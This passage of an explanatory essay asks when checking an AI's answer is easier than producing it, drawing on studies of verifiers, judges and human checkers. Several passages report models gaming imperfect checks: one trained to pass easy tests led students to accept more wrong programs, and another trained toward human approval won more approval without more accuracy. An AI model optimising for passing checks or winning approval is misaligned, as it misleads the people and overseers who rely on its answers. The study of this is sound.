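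The two sides are partly answering different questions. The commenter compares checking with solving, while Wentworth asks whether checking is reliable enough. Wentworth's question matters more for a layperson with a chatbot's answer, who could not have solved the problem anyway and needs to know how long a check takes and how often it fails.

Whether solving or checking is harder also depends on how many right answers a problem has, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. If there is only one, anyone who can solve the problem can check a proposed answer by solving it and comparing, so checking takes at most slightly more work than solving. If there are many, producing one may be easier than judging any given answer. They compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may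 be hard to draw.

### Five conditions for easy checking

Wei lists five conditions that make answers easy to verify. The table tests each on cases from earlier sections.

| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good answer is | A Hadamard matrix | Humanity's Last Exam, where experts disputed 15.4% of the answers |
| A check takes a few seconds | A Hadamard matrix | A Phase 3 drug trial |
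| A checker can handle many answers at once | Programs with automatic tests | AI answers that professionals check for about $85 each |
| The result of the check closely tracks real quality | A formal proof of the right statement | SWE-bench changes, since maintainers would reject about half of those that pass the tests |
| The check ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them | Hurricane forecasts, by distance | Formal proofs |

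Wei was writing about training AI systems, and he argues that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Some of the conditions matter less to a person checking a single answer. Ranking mainly helps developers who want to reward gradual improvement, and most people can spare more than a few seconds to check an answer.

Wei's list of conditions leaves out two things that matter to a layperson. The first is who is checking, since specialists may all agree about something that a layperson can't judge. The second is whether a check stays reliable once developers start training models to pass it.

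Wei points out that some answers take far longer to check than to propose. A person can recommend eating "only bison and broccoli" in a few seconds, but finding out whether the diet is good for most people would take years. He also explains that people can make checking easier by doing part of the work in advance, such as by writing an answer key or a good set of tests. Experts did this for the Riemann hypothesis by examining Mathlib's formal statement of it before anyone had a proof.

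### When answers are chosen because they pass

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, add robustness to the requirements that a good verifier be accurate and use few resources. A robust verifier stays accurate when a model has trained against it. Even without training, generating many answers and keeping the ones that pass can make its verdicts less reliable.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Suppose a share *a* of a model's attempts are right, and the check passes every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share of passing answers that are wrong is then

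(1 − *a*)*f* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Suppose a strict check passes only one wrong answer in 200. On a question where one attempt in ten passes, about 5% of the passing answers are wrong. On a harder question where only one attempt in 100 passes, about half are wrong, because right answers are so much rarer. A check that works well on ordinary questions can therefore fail on the questions where people most need a superhuman answer.

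*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that each kind of bug in an automatic checker lets through a recognisable type of mistake. Searching for high scores then produces more and more mistakes of that type.

Reddy and Karmakar demonstrated the effect with very short programs. They used a crude statistical judge to score the programs without running them, and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more programs improved the results up to about 512 programs, then made them worse. With 2,048 programs, the highest-scoring one matched 10% of the required outputs on average. When the researchers ran the programs and picked the best performer, it matched 83%.

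In a larger set of artificial programs, results levelled off instead of falling. When language models judged ordinary coding problems, the weaker judge became less reliable as the number of attempts grew, and a stronger one held up better. A model told to fool the judge failed to raise its scores. But searching through honest attempts for ones the judge overrated did produce large errors, so an answer can mislead a judge even if nobody designed it to.

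Human judges can also be misled into approving wrong answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training a model made people approve many more of its answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. A proof checker accepts an invalid proof only if its code has a bug.

### What tests on models add

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models check answers better than they produce them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to recent olympiad problems. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps and found 58% of them correct. Each model then graded its own steps. On all but a few problems, it graded a larger share of them correctly than it had written correctly.

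This comparison is easy to pass. If a model accepted every step without reading it, its accuracy would equal the share of steps that were right. It can do better by rejecting slightly more wrong steps than right ones, which is also the condition for beating the deference baseline.

A model can miss most of the errors and still judge more steps correctly than it would by accepting every step. GPT-4.1, an older model, accepted 98% of the right steps and 86% of the wrong ones, as calculated from its published scores. It would therefore have judged about 63% of all the steps correctly, compared with 58% if it had accepted them all.

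Chandak and colleagues used a much stricter test, in which a model had to accept the right answer to a question and separately reject every wrong option. On two sets of questions, models did about as well on this test as they did at producing answers. But a model that judged each of ten options with 95% accuracy would get all ten right only about 60% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. So whether researchers find a gap between checking and producing answers depends heavily on how they score checking.

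The kind of question matters too. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models had a bigger advantage in checking answers to Sudoku, logic puzzles and some maths problems than in checking factual recall, where checking takes much the same knowledge as answering. It gives multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) as a task where checking doesn't save nearly as much work as it does in Sudoku.

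Matrix multiplication has a checking shortcut known as Freivalds' algorithm. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 grids of numbers the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A computer can check the result with about three million. It multiplies the second grid by a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplies the first grid by the result, and compares the outcome with the claimed product multiplied by the same list. Repeating this 20 times, with a new random list each time, leaves less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error. A task may look as hard to check as to solve only because nobody has found a shortcut yet.

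### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (*The Future of Facts*, 2026) did find a gap on factual questions, but only under some conditions. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". At first the models could neither state nor confirm these facts. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could state them, and with further training most could do both, which closed the gap.

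Commercial models show a similar pattern with real facts. When the researchers asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they showed it scores instead, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. For widely reported facts, such as recent share prices, there was little or no gap because the models could usually both give the right answer and check one they were shown.

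Unlike when it checks a Sudoku, a model recognising a fact has only its memory to compare the answer with. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on changed versions of the invented facts, the models gave the new answers, but when asked about each version, they confirmed both.

### Choosing between answers and judging one

Many of the experiments with people used two-choice questions, which make checking look easier than it is. Chandak and colleagues argue that anyone who can reliably judge single answers can also choose between several, by judging each in turn. But someone who is good at choosing may not be able to judge a single answer, because choosing relies on a guarantee that one of the options is right. A person could pick the better of two Lojban translations every time and still not notice when both are wrong.

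Multiple-choice options can also give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options from a test called MMLU-Pro, without the questions. It picked the right one out of ten 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In one question about a gas, nine options ended in the unit "J/K" and the right one was a plain "0".

When Chandak and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options from the GPQA Diamond questions that still made sense without them, models' scores fell by more than 20 points. They also had models judge single answers without an answer key. For leading models, over 80% of the mistakes were wrong answers accepted as correct, so a second AI system may be too ready to accept an answer when a person asks it to check just one.

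### Why this doesn't carry over to people

Most of these tests compare a model with itself, so the checker has the same knowledge as the writer. A layperson checking a model's answer usually has much less. Leike also assumes a fairly even match between people with AI assistance and AI systems that are "similarly smart".

Weak models judging the work of strong ones are a closer parallel. In Hard2Verify, the weaker verifiers marked nearly every step correct, and models that were better at solving problems were generally better at finding errors. Mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, were the easiest to catch. If the same is true of people, laypeople will have fewer errors to find as models improve, but those errors will be harder to find.

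Unlike the models in Hard2Verify, people can search the web, run a program or phone a specialist. But they also get tired, and in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants grew more confident in wrong answers while researching them.

The effort of checking also differs between models and people. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o used 193 tokens per maths problem when it checked a smaller model's answers and 483 when it solved the problems itself, with equal final accuracy. A person who spends twenty minutes looking for a reliable source on contract law is doing work that these token counts don't include.

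### Nine cases compared

The table gives one result from each of the nine earlier sections on particular kinds of answer. A dash means the section gives no time limit.

| Case | Who judged | Time | Tools | Result | What did the checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | Adjacent experts | Over 35 minutes on average | Web, no AI | 34% right (guessing: 25%) | Their own attempts to answer |
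| GPT-4's answers on law, surgery and Lojban | UK freelancers | About 20 minutes | Web, no chatbots | 74% right (GPT-4 alone: 75%) | Searches about the answer's claims |
| Sentences from Gemini's answers | An AI checker, with online workers for doubtful cases | – | Search results and quotations | 91.3% right (checker alone: 87.7%) | Mostly the AI checker |
| Two statements about science or technology | Online workers | Six short turns of debate | Two AI debaters, no web | 57.6% right, up from 41.3% | The debaters' criticisms of each other |
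| Programs from a model trained to pass easy tests | Computing students | 10 minutes | Their own tests | 54.3% right, down from 68.7% before the training | A few simple inputs |
| Medical scenarios | Members of the UK public | – | A chatbot | At most 34.5% named a relevant condition (models alone: 94.9%) | People's sense of which suggestion fitted |
| A 668-row Hadamard matrix | Anyone with a computer | Seconds | A short program | Confirmed | A count of matching signs |
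| The Riemann hypothesis | A layperson with a rented computer | Under 4 minutes, plus setting up | Proof checkers | Confirmed | The checkers, and experts who had examined the statement |
| The drug rentosertib | Patients, doctors and regulators | Three to four years | A randomised trial | Not yet known | What happens to the patients |

These results come from different tasks, so a higher percentage in one row does not mean its method is better. In three of the first six rows, people worked with an AI system that was usually right. Only the fact-checkers improved on it, by judging just the sentences on which the AI was least confident.

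In the last three rows, how persuasive the answer is hardly matters. A layperson may find the Riemann proof suspicious or the drug's chemistry impressive, but will get the same result from the proof checker or the trial as anyone else.

### Where the advantage disappears

The cost of checking an answer has roughly three parts: finding out exactly what a right answer must satisfy, getting the evidence, and comparing the two. For the Hadamard matrix, the requirement takes one sentence, the evidence is the grid itself, and the comparison takes seconds. Checking loses its advantage over solving if any of the three parts becomes too expensive, or if the comparison stops being reliable. This can happen in six ways:

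1. Nobody has an exact specification. SWE-bench's tests covered only part of what maintainers wanted from a change to their code.
2. The answer claims that something does not exist, or that nothing better does. An AI agent's few failed attempts to detect changes in a model's data could not show that every method would fail.
3. The definitions are about as much work as a solution would be. To know what Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups means, someone has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions.
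4. Only a specialist would notice the flaw. A homeowner can look up both laws that GPT-4o cited about a fence without learning that a different rule might apply.
5. The evidence is out of reach. Anthropic and OpenAI did not even name the algorithms in which they had found weaknesses.
6. Training or selection has favoured answers that win approval. Students made many more mistakes about a model's programs after it had trained to pass easy tests.

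Some of these problems have partial solutions. The carpenter's two multipliers, for example, prove that no better plan exists. Experts can also write and debate a specification once, and many people can then use it.

But writing a specification can be as hard as solving the problem. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes it as a kind of generation, because the writer has to think of every requirement without an answer in front of them. People often recognise a requirement only when an answer fails to meet it.

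Everyday requests can have several of the six problems at once. Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who delivers a large piece of code for an app. The buyer wants it to do the right thing and have no security holes. Describing "the right thing" precisely enough for software to check could take as much work as writing the code. To confirm that the code has no security holes, the buyer would have to show that something does not exist, and an ordinary buyer would not recognise most holes anyway.
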